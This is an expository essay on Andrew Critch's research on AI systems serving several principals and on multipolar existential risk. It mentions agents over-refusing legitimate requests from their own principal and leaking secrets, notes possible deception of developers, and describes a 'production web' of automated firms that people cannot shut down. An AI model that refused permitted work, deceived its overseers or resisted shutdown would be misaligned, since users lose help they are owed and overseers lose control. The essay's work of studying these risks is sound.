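In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system of this kind. It moves one square at a time around a grid called FrozenLake. Principal 1 wants it to reach a square marked 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach a square marked 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of going wrong. The researchers computed the policy with a standard approximation method, using 331 possible divisions of weight between the principals.

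In the first run, the world had no slipping, as Principal 1 expected. The system set off towards goal 2. Principal 1 assigned each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 assigned it 0.8, so each one raised Principal 1's relative weight by a quarter. After eight successful moves, that weight was about six times its starting value, and at the ninth frame the system turned towards goal 1.

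In a slippery world, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and the system headed for goal 2. Each update multiplies the weight, so no later observation can raise it from zero. A principal who is certain that something won't happen can therefore lose all influence permanently if it does.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward during each run, since a principal who expects nothing more from the system may want to end the arrangement. At each point, they ran 100 simulations of the world as that principal believed it to be. In the first run, Principal 2 thought the system had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until it turned away, when their expected reward fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1 saw at once that the system would never reach goal 1.

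These runs illustrate the theorem in one simple setting. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, wanted more experiments in settings where the system can see only part of its surroundings. Another objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the system calculates its policy from models it has from the start instead of learning from rewards.

### What Critch hoped to achieve

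In his interview with Filan, Critch said he wants people to share control of AI systems because sharing a very powerful technology is fairer and people who share it don't have to fight over it. In their paper, Critch and Russell describe two nations that can't agree on a policy for a joint system. Each might build its own and race the other, which would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch states in the paper that his main motivation for it was to start research that could avert such races.

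*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the 2017 result, takes this argument further. It holds that which group's values a superintelligence has matters little compared with whether it has anyone's values at all. Competing groups would then have much to gain from working together, if they could agree on terms.

Pareto optimality helps the two sides agree on terms. Each side will sign only if the deal looks better than what it would do if the talks failed, and neither knows exactly how good the other's alternative is. If the plan could be improved for one side without making the other worse off, the talks might fail needlessly. Critch and Russell apply the same reasoning to smaller cases, such as office software that a team controls or a security system that several companies share. They think people will give up individual control more readily if the shared version looks better to each of them.

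But Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a system that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto optimal, and no one would expect two nations to agree to such a system.

### Fairness against cooperation

Critch warned Filan against reading the theorem as advice. It describes what a system must do *if* it is to be Pareto optimal by its principals' own beliefs, and he thinks many bad outcomes can follow from that.

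Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose Filan knew that the recording software violated its users' privacy, while Critch assumed that it was fine. Both would agree to record, but Critch would agree only because he was misinformed, and he would find out later that he had lost. A shared AI system could repeat this at every step, so a principal with poor information would lose a little more influence each time. When Filan asked how the work could make the world worse, Critch described a case in which people adopt the formula because it looks good to all of them at the start, but some then do very badly because their beliefs were wrong.

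Filan replied that markets already reward people who know more, and that markets seem stable. Critch, who has worked in finance, thought the stock market did some good and said he wouldn't abolish it. But he cited Occupy Wall Street as a revolt against it, and worried about a world where the few who can afford the best predictions end up with most of the resources.

The cake example shows how bad such an agreement can be. Whatever the colour turns out to be, one owner gets 30 and the other gets 0, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. Both owners prefer the bet only because each expects to win it, and they can't both be right about the odds. Economists call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

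One remedy is to respect unanimous preferences only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses such conditions. A rule of this kind doesn't require the decider to accept the bet on the cake, but it can still fail when people have different private information. Suppose Alice knows only that horse 1 won't win a three-horse race, Bob knows only that horse 2 won't, and each thinks the remaining two horses are equally likely to win. Both are then indifferent between betting on horse 3 and betting against it, even though their combined knowledge implies that horse 3 will win. Economists are still looking for better conditions, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes two.

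But refusing to settle such bets takes away a deal that both sides wanted, which may do great harm if the alternative is an arms race. Critch described this trade-off between fairness and cooperation to Filan. He thought that one should add fairness as a constraint, but didn't know how to balance the two.

Critch would prefer the principals to share what they know before the system starts, perhaps compensating whoever knew more. In the horse race, a short conversation would solve the problem. His 2017 paper lists trading information this way as an open problem, and suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for what another has observed.

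### A policy that every principal can read

As in open-source game theory, the principals agree before the system acts, and they all know the policy it will follow. Critch assumes common knowledge of the policy, as if all the principals had read the system's source code together. Bob accepts getting nothing if the cake is red because he can see that he will get all of it if the cake is green.

The mathematics is different, though, because only one system acts. No program has to prove anything about another, so Löb's theorem plays no part. The 2017 paper cites Critch's 2016 theorem once, in the last of its six open problems. That problem concerns the model's assumption of a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, which is unrealistic if others can copy or simulate the system. Critch warns that "very strange cooperative equilibria" may then exist between copies of the system,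 and gives his 2016 paper as the example.

Critch and Russell come closer to the idea of institutions that read each other. They call for bargaining models with partly transparent principals, since people and institutions can detect one another's intentions to some extent. They don't cite the 2016 theorem when they say this.

A readable policy also doesn't bind the people who agreed to it. A nation whose weight has dropped to almost nothing may be able to switch the shared system off. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem for contracts, which they expect to contain similar implicit bets. Such a contract works only if the parties will still honour it once they know who lost the bet.

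The principals' beliefs are harder to inspect than the policy, but the theorem assumes that both are common knowledge and that the principals still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior beliefs can't have common knowledge of a disagreement, so Filan asked whether such a disagreement makes sense. Critch answered that people don't start from the same beliefs, because they differ in genes, culture and education. He also doubted that they ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a testable prediction about whether users will end up distressed, then go home without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed".

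This is a good answer to Aumann, but it also counts against Critch's own theorem, which assumes the common knowledge that he thinks people lack. A system built on the theorem could reduce a principal's influence because of a misunderstanding that more conversation would have cleared up.

### Getting people to show what they want

The system also has to learn what its principals believe and want, and they may have reasons to mislead it. The cake example shows that the betting doesn't always prevent cheating, although one NeurIPS reviewer thought it would, since a principal benefits from providing a model that predicts well.

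Suppose Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice, who still thinks red is 90% likely, tells the robot 50%. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies her weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9. Splitting the cake then scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27, so the robot splits it. By lying, Alice raises her expected payoff from 27 to 29. Bob's expected payoff, by his own beliefs, drops to 18, less than he would get if they always shared.

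Critch had listed learning and honesty among his open problems. Research on "assistance games" addressed both for utilities, but not for differing beliefs. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human without knowing at first what the human wants. With one human, the two share a goal, so the human benefits from teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several humans, each of whom would like the robot to favour them. Critch joined four of the same researchers, including Russell, for a second paper later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020).

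In both papers, the humans first demonstrate what they like, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. People can gain by exaggerating in their demonstrations. Suppose two people share an office and a robot sets the temperature to the average of what they demonstrate. If one chooses 18 degrees, the other, who wants 22, can get exactly that by choosing 26. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can quickly calculate this kind of exaggeration for a common family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent it.

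The earlier paper tested manipulation on a 5-by-6 grid, where the robot learned from two humans. The second human did best by demonstrating honestly when the first cared about something the second also liked, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first cared only about something else.

A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 seems to rule out a general solution. A procedure is "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that, broadly speaking, every straightforward procedure either allows only two outcomes, lets a single person choose, or is a random mixture of procedures of these two kinds. Neither kind would be acceptable for a system meant to serve everyone.

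The second paper avoids the theorem by making people's demonstrations affect their own rewards. Suppose that the person who sets the office to 26 degrees has to work in that heat while the robot learns. Exaggerating now makes that person less comfortable. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure "collegial" when people get enough of their reward from their own actions in this way. Let β be the importance of the demonstration compared with the robot's later action, and suppose that utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M. If the robot takes one action, a person who lies can gain at most M from it but loses at least β, because a worse demonstration is worth at least one point less. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore always best. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because it covers procedures in which people care only about the final outcome.

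Smaller values of β help as well. For example, three people might vote on three options, with the most votes winning and ties broken at random. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. If the other two voters split between your second and third choices, voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie, which is worth one-third to you on average. You would do better to vote for your second choice if its utility is more than one-third, as it is for one-third of all possible utilities. If you also have to live with the option you voted for, for as long as with the group's choice (β = 1), only one-ninth of possible utilities give you any reason to lie.

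The researchers apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, with no consequences for themselves. The paper argues that if Tay had learned from what people wrote in their work accounts, they would have faced consequences for making the same remarks.

Even honest demonstrations reveal too little about what people value. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it in a demonstration. The paper proposes a robot that carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they have to move on to their second and third choices. This limits how far the result can fall short of the best possible total, though the limit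 loosens roughly with the square root of the number of options.

The main weakness of the collegial approach is that it works less well the more the robot's actions matter. It needs a large β, which means people must care more about what they do during the demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards. That may be true for an office thermostat. But if a system made important decisions for millions of people over many years, they would care far more about those decisions than about any demonstration they could give, and Gibbard's theorem would apply again.

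### AI agents with several users

Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers from various groups had been interested in his 2017 result, but that no whole lab had taken it up and there had not been much follow-up work. Since then, companies have begun to use AI agents that take instructions from several people, and the general problem has become practical. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that researchers have usually studied how to align one AI system with one person ("single-single" alignment), while the law has long dealt with agents who serve several principals with conflicting interests.

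Some recent papers question whether a technical rule could settle such conflicts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user as possible principals of one agent, and treats whose interests come first as partly a question of governance. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as a negotiation among principals, whose shared preferences shrink quickly as the number of principals grows. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a stronger argument, by Henselmans and colleagues, that one system can't be fairly aligned with multiple stakeholders at all.

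In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 language models serve several users at once. They model the problem as a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with limits on what the agent may do and reveal. They fixed the weights in advance, so they tested whether an agent follows given priorities and left open how to choose those priorities.

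In one task, simulated employees of different rank gave the agent instructions. When their instructions conflicted, nearly all the models became worse at carrying out the ones they should have followed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. In another task, some users tried to talk the agent into revealing information it was supposed to keep confidential. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. In the hardest task, the agent had to schedule a meeting for people who revealed their availability gradually. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time.

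People who can't agree on a shared agent may each send their own. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that had to represent one principal in conversation with someone whose interests might conflict with the principal's, such as a buyer who wants to know the lowest price a seller would accept. Nine models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of cases. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. Li and Shi tried two ways of making agents more loyal, and found that agents that leaked fewer secrets also refused more legitimate requests.

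## Why does Critch hold that aligning each AI system is not enough?

An AI agent that serves its own principal perfectly can still harm everyone else. Critch wrote two long texts about this problem in 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) describes 29 directions for technical research that might help prevent human extinction. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, November 2020) scores ten existing fields by how much they help with existential safety.

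Both texts distinguish AI alignment from existential safety, two goals that people often treat as one. AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants. Existential safety means preventing AI from causing harm comparable to or worse than human extinction. ARCHES covers only extinction, because people can agree more easily on what counts as extinction. About half of Critch's motivation for the November post was a worry that alignment research, which usually deals with one person and one system, would not be enough for existential safety.

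### Harm that no customer wants

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explains his concern using air pollution. Driving gets Alice to work on time, but her exhaust harms everyone a little, including her, and the total harm may exceed her benefit. She drives anyway because her own share of the harm is tiny. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Critch thinks extinction is most likely to come from externalities between AI systems with different designers and owners, even if each system does what its owner wants.

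He also expects companies to solve much of the alignment problem because customers pay for products that do what they want. He thinks companies will neglect work that is both hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A government can make Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars follow the same rules on its roads, but no regulator can do this worldwide.

Another difficulty is that people disagree about what they want from AI. Some people, but not all, would accept a 1% risk of dying to double their lifespan. One response would be to build a superintelligent machine, align it with its creator and ask it how to organise society. Critch calls this approach mathematically valid, but he thinks it would make institutions race to be the creator. He prefers to think in terms of *delegation*, the relationship between those who want something done and the people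 or machines that do it for them.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone alive agreed that it should stop. A technology can be prepotent even if people could still steer the change.

A system could be prepotent without outperforming people at everything. It might do science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene, or persuade nations to hand over their resources. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal just by multiplying faster than its immune system can respond. For this reason, Critch and Krueger avoid basing their argument on "superintelligence", which usually means an intellect much better than the best human minds in nearly every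 field.

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless its developers took great care. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which people would be unlikely to survive on. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most ways of transforming the whole planet would upset at least one of the conditions people need. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* if humanity could not survive its deployment.

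The comparison with an arbitrary planet is the weakest part of this argument, because developers don't choose their systems at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much care people take, and they don't try to say how much would be enough. But they count any collection of automated decision-makers as an "AI system", so an economy of automated companies could be prepotent even if nobody had designed it as a whole.

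### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger distinguish four cases of delegation by whether one or several humans delegate to one or several AI systems. An institution can count as one human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it that way. In each case, people need to understand what the AI will do, instruct it, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Their 29 research directions follow this scheme.

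| Who delegates to what | Understanding | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI system ("single/single") | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| One human, several AI systems ("single/multi") | 13–16 | 17–20 | Problems only |
| Several humans, one AI system ("multi/single") | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Several humans, several AI systems ("multi/multi") | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

Single/single delegation comes first because the other cases build on it. If researchers can't get one system to serve one person, more complicated arrangements are unlikely to go well. Critch and Krueger list each research direction under the earliest case to which it contributes, so having only four directions under multi/multi delegation doesn't mean they consider it unimportant.

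Critch and Krueger expect any powerful single/single system (one stakeholder, one AI system) to turn into a multi/multi situation (multiple stakeholders, multiple AI systems) soon after it starts working. They call this the *multiplicity thesis*. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to reproduce it.

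If they are right, progress on single/single delegation can make the world more dangerous. Suppose a breakthrough lets ten companies release systems that each serve one customer well. The breakthrough also helps research on how many systems and many people interact, but that research takes time. The ten systems, which nobody has designed to interact, begin to affect one another as soon as they are released.

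People might cope without any technical preparation. In 1987, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But on 6 May 2010, trading algorithms run by competing firms produced a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger give both examples without predicting which will be the better guide. They conclude only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the answers. This conclusion is much easier to defend than Critch's claim in the November post that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety".

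### Where open-source game theory comes in

Program equilibrium appears in two of the 29 directions. In both, Critch links it to his earlier work by citing his theorem about programs that cooperate by finding proofs.

Direction 12 concerns one human's control of one AI system. Developers can in principle record every internal state of their system, so it is at least partly readable to them. Critch and Krueger ask whether such a system could learn to deceive its developers and, if not, why not. They also ask whether its mere existence could corrupt the developers, much as owning a social media platform gives a company a constant incentive to make it more engaging. They cite Critch's theorem to show that readable agents can reach outcomes that opaque agents can't. But the theorem assumes there is no deception, both here and when applied to institutions.

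Direction 29, the last on the list, is about how people could keep a place in an economy full of AI systems that cooperate with one another. Humans may be too slow or make worse decisions. AI systems also can't inspect a person's mind as they can inspect a program, so they might trust people less than they trust each other. Critch and Krueger worry that a highly cooperative machine economy could exclude people because it is hard to prove mathematically that a person is trustworthy.

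They suggest looking for a *human-compatible equilibrium*. Let H be a person, Q an AI system, and P a program that models the person's decisions. The three form such an equilibrium if P and Q are in a program equilibrium and P's play against Q is an excellent predictor of H's. This gives the person some assurance that nobody will gain by replacing them, but only to the extent that P is accurate and Q relies on it.

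Researchers could build an example from existing programs that model human thought by sampling possible decisions. Critch and Krueger propose using the structure of Löb's theorem, as DUPOC does, to keep two such programs from calling each other forever. They acknowledge that a program able to reach equilibrium with Q might have to be very unlike a human being.

Both directions come with the warning that their results could help AI systems cooperate with one another while leaving people out. People might then lose their economic role and eventually their skills. So by 2020, Critch saw cooperation between readable programs as a possible danger as well as a benefit.

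Transparency has a wider role in ARCHES. Direction 1 is about making a single system's reasoning visible to people, and Direction 14 is about making messages between AI systems understandable. Direction 28, however, recommends that developers obscure the code of a publicly available system if someone could modify it into a threat to public safety. DUPOC would probably defect against a program with obscured code. Developers could reduce this conflict by showing the code only to trusted inspectors.

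### What Critch thought of his own field

The scores in Critch's November post are out of 10, and he describes them as entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" is the expected effect of new contributions on existential safety, including their use by people who don't care about it. "Educational value" is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from working in the field. "Neglect" is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed.

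| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
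| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Agent foundations is the theory of what agents are and how they decide. Critch's work on Löb's theorem belongs to it, and he lists his own paper among the field's valuable examples, noting the conflict of interest. He rates it highest of the ten fields for educational value but gives it only 3 for helpfulness.

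Critch considered the work powerful, and his low score of 3 reflects both the good and the harm he thought it could do. A precise theory of decisions could help people make AI safe, but it could also help advertisers control public opinion or help someone build a decision-making system that is bad for humanity.

Critch gives a calculation to show why foundations matter. Suppose people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55% sure that nothing goes wrong, each delegation must be about 99.99994% safe, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Critch thinks reaching this standard requires a very good understanding of what happens when an agent makes a decision.

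Critch advises learning agent foundations and then applying it in fields that make AI easier to govern. He does this himself when he discusses interpretability, the study of making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people. He thinks its most important use may be helping rival institutions and nations cooperate on projects that rely heavily on AI, and he cites his Löb paper as evidence that transparency can make cooperation easier. This evidence is indirect, though, because interpretability tools give only partial insight, while DUPOC needs a complete proof.

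Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems that interact. Critch gives it only 2 for helpfulness, although he is very worried about interacting systems, because he expects companies to use the research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Work on cooperation between separately trained agents could prevent destructive conflicts, but it could also make it easier for machines to cooperate in ways that harm people. He still gives the field 6 for educational value, because its researchers see how hard it is to get many agents to behave well together.

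Computational social choice studies how algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Critch gives it a helpfulness score of 7 because he expects companies to sell well-aligned AI widely. He thinks events will then move too fast for people to follow, so society will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave the design of these algorithms to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied the design questions themselves could not check the systems' answers.

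Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch rates it 8 for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value, because little technical work on it existed in 2020.

Some of Critch's forecasts for 2030 can be roughly checked against work from 2025 and 2026. In agent foundations, open-source game theory has gained momentum. Duclaux and colleagues used AI agents to write most of their library of computer-checked proofs, and Critch's forecast of 7 may prove too high if that spreads to the rest of the field. His forecast of 4 for computational social choice still looks plausible, since Yang and colleagues, for example, left open how a group of users should set an agent's priorities. His forecast of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning looks optimistic given related work on language models, such as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's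 experiments, in which deceptive agents could form stable populations.

### Governance demands

Critch thinks technical researchers can help most by preparing for what he calls *governance demands*. These are social and political pressures on AI developers to cause or avoid some large effect on society. Examples include "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction".

Lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible. Companies can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the methods needed to meet it are ten years away, but less easily if the methods are one year away or already exist. Researchers can therefore make a rule easier to pass by anticipating the demand and starting to publish solutions before it becomes urgent. Critch calls this "legitimising" the demand. He warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since that would undermine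 trust in the process.

Accountability is his most detailed example. A drug company needs permission to create a synthetic virus, and it has to follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit them. Critch wrote in 2020 that technology companies faced almost no such rules for what they built in their own laboratories, even if it was a dangerous superintelligence. He hoped that researchers who disliked opaque algorithms would come to dislike opaque companies too.

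Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, used a similar comparison against Critch in the comments. Makers of medical devices already have to document their development and testing, and regulators can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any new research. His argument is strong for record-keeping and audits. But if a rule requires a system to be fair, auditors also need a way to test for fairness, which research can help develop.

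Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that many demands will require AI systems to have a vaguely described property, such as being "fair". To comply, developers have to train a system to behave that way and ensure that it still does so in unfamiliar conditions. Much of the relevant research falls under preference learning and robustness, two fields that Critch rated as nearly worthless for existential safety, giving each a helpfulness score of 1. If Shah is right, Critch's own strategy depends on that research.

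Filan, who later interviewed Critch about negotiable reinforcement learning, objected that many governance demands are unjust. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get lenient rules for themselves and strict ones for newcomers. In other cases, people regulate an activity they know little about and don't want to allow. Filan thought most readers would see this in conservative US states' abortion rules, liberal states' gun rules, or both.

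Filan also questioned Critch's praise for the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Critch had described it as setting humanity's bargaining position, at least in Europe, on how companies use data. Filan replied that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe. He said the law changed who controls the companies, but whether that change was good was still a question. He accepted that existential safety would probably benefit if more people could make demands of AI companies, since almost everyone wants humanity to survive.

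Critch answered that he valued the privacy law because it started a process in which governments decide what companies may do with data about people. He also valued fairness research because it got engineers to think about fairness at all, even if they had not yet found the best definition. He added that people fight less when things are fairer, which makes the world safer. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should support only demands that are actually legitimate. Anyone who follows his strategy therefore has to judge which demands deserve support, because showing that companies can obey a rule doesn't show that the rule is good.

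### Could existing institutions do the job?

Christiano, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on program cooperation, questioned whether Critch's wider agenda was needed. He argued that if researchers learn to align an AI system with one person, they can also align one with a company or a government. AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies, as people do now. If society becomes too complicated to follow, aligned systems can help people understand and influence it. He agreed that many problems would remain, but wanted to know which of them called for technical research. He thought improving institutions directly was among the most valuable things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

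Christiano also defended alignment research itself. Critch had written that it could help existential safety in two main ways. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide, or it could let someone build a powerful system to make the world safer, which Critch thought amounted to taking over the world. Christiano replied that alignment research has a more direct benefit. Very capable AI systems might pursue goals that nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do.

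Critch and Christiano disagree partly about how companies decide when to release products. Critch's view is roughly that a company releases a product once it reaches a set level of reliability, such as 99%. Research that improves reliability would then bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable, and Critch thinks that faster releases leave society less time to agree on treaties. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case the research would make the released product more reliable.

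Neither of them offered data. Even on Critch's model, the company's standard might be too low. Another commenter, Nisan, argued that a product could pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits while still being misaligned enough to threaten humanity. Better alignment methods could then prevent a disaster, and having them would also make it easier to require companies to use them.

Critch's main reply was that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to get what they want doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wrote that an AI system also has to fit into society, which requires it to be transparent, "legibly beneficial, and legibly fair". Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whether it treats them fairly, and the resulting instability and competition will increase the risk of extinction. A very well-aligned system might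 redesign itself to be more legible because its users would benefit, but Critch didn't want to rely on that. He thought developers had to build systems that fit into society from the start to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

This explains why serving each user well might not be enough, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, who asked what would stop companies and governments from using aligned AI to build the arrangements Critch wanted. Critch referred him to a follow-up post about harmful processes that continue no matter which agents carry them out.

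Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about the size of different risks. He estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from systems that don't try to do what people want, if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it. He was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the other risks. Problems other than misaligned individual systems made up the largest share of Critch's total estimate of existential failure.

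### Is this the legibility of the 2022 paper?

Critch's reply to Christiano predates his 2022 paper with Dennis and Russell, but it shares the basic idea behind legible cooperation, that good behaviour isn't enough if others can't verify it. DUPOC defects when it can't verify that its opponent will cooperate, and Critch expects people to fight over an AI system that they can't judge.

But the two ideas differ in what others have to verify. The ferry company Alder only needs to know whether its rival Birch will keep a boat ready. Suppose Birch uses an AI system to decide which islands get a ferry on stormy days, and the islanders want to know whether the system is fair. They could read all its code, agree on exactly what it will do, and still disagree about whether it is fair. No proof can settle that question until they agree on what "fair" means.

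The reply is also less precise about who does the checking and how. DUPOC's code and proof limit specify both, but Critch sets no comparable standard for society. He doesn't mention his theorem in the reply. He makes the connection only in the post itself, where he cites the theorem to support interpretability research.

"Legibly fair" is therefore a looser idea than legible cooperation, but it is stricter in one respect. People who have to live with an AI system would need an explanation they could read, whereas DUPOC, with a high enough limit, could accept a proof far too long for a person to check.

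## Could humanity lose out with no single AI system to blame?

The follow-up post to which Critch referred Christiano is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or AI system being the cause. All of them take place in a multipolar world, where many AI systems or institutions hold power and none controls the rest.

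### The production web

The main story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff and even settle some conflicts. Firms that don't automate fall behind, which pushes everyone to automate more.

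The mostly automated firms close deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. They include materials, real estate, construction and utility firms, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms, which Critch calls the *production web*, can supply all their own needs. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

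At this stage, people have little reason to complain, because the firms sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators have no paper trail to audit. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A legal case is also hard to bring, because the test under competition law is whether consumers are worse off.

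Eventually everyone realises that the firms are pursuing objectives that people can't survive. By then the firms' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer need to please people, and their production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until everyone is dead.

Critch then retells the story with different details.

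| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later. The firms bypass the banks. |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later. |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. |
| 1d | Organisations run by software build the web within months. |

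In version 1d, a fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software, which developers use to set up decentralised autonomous organisations. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One builds free homes, which makes the public like the organisations. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and agree to divide the planet among themselves to avoid a conflict.

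In a shorter story, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each has promised all-out retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. This happens whether the system retaliates automatically or misinforms officials who have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but Critch argues that deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause.

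### What "agent-agnostic" means

Critch calls such a pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), meaning a process in society that continues much the same whichever agents carry out its parts. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still ends up in the same place. Changing the whole group's plans may even be easier than persuading one friend alone not to go.

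In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Firms that produce faster grow while slower ones shrink, whichever jobs they automate first. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop that keeps automation on course, and thinks it lets us predict that machines will replace people, even if we don't know exactly how. He thinks some RAAPs are good, and supports a proposal for market-like competition between ways of regulating AI because it could protect society through a similar process.

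Suppose one firm in the web appoints directors who refuse to automate. The outcome stays the same if rivals can do that firm's work, profit from doing it, and take over before the refusal has any wider effect. It can change if the firm is the only source of something the others need, such as an advanced chip, or if regulators make everyone follow its example. It can also change if refusing costs so little that cautious firms keep most of their customers. One reviewer of Critch's post, who recommends it to everyone he mentors on alignment, was still not convinced that so much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

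Even where the claim is true, it applies only to replacing one or a few participants. Replacing all of them with agents that care about human survival might still prevent the disaster. Critch accepts this. He compares agent-based and process-based explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. Agent-based explanations suggest giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and process-based explanations suggest reducing competitive pressure. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

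### Where would an aligned firm turn against its shareholders?

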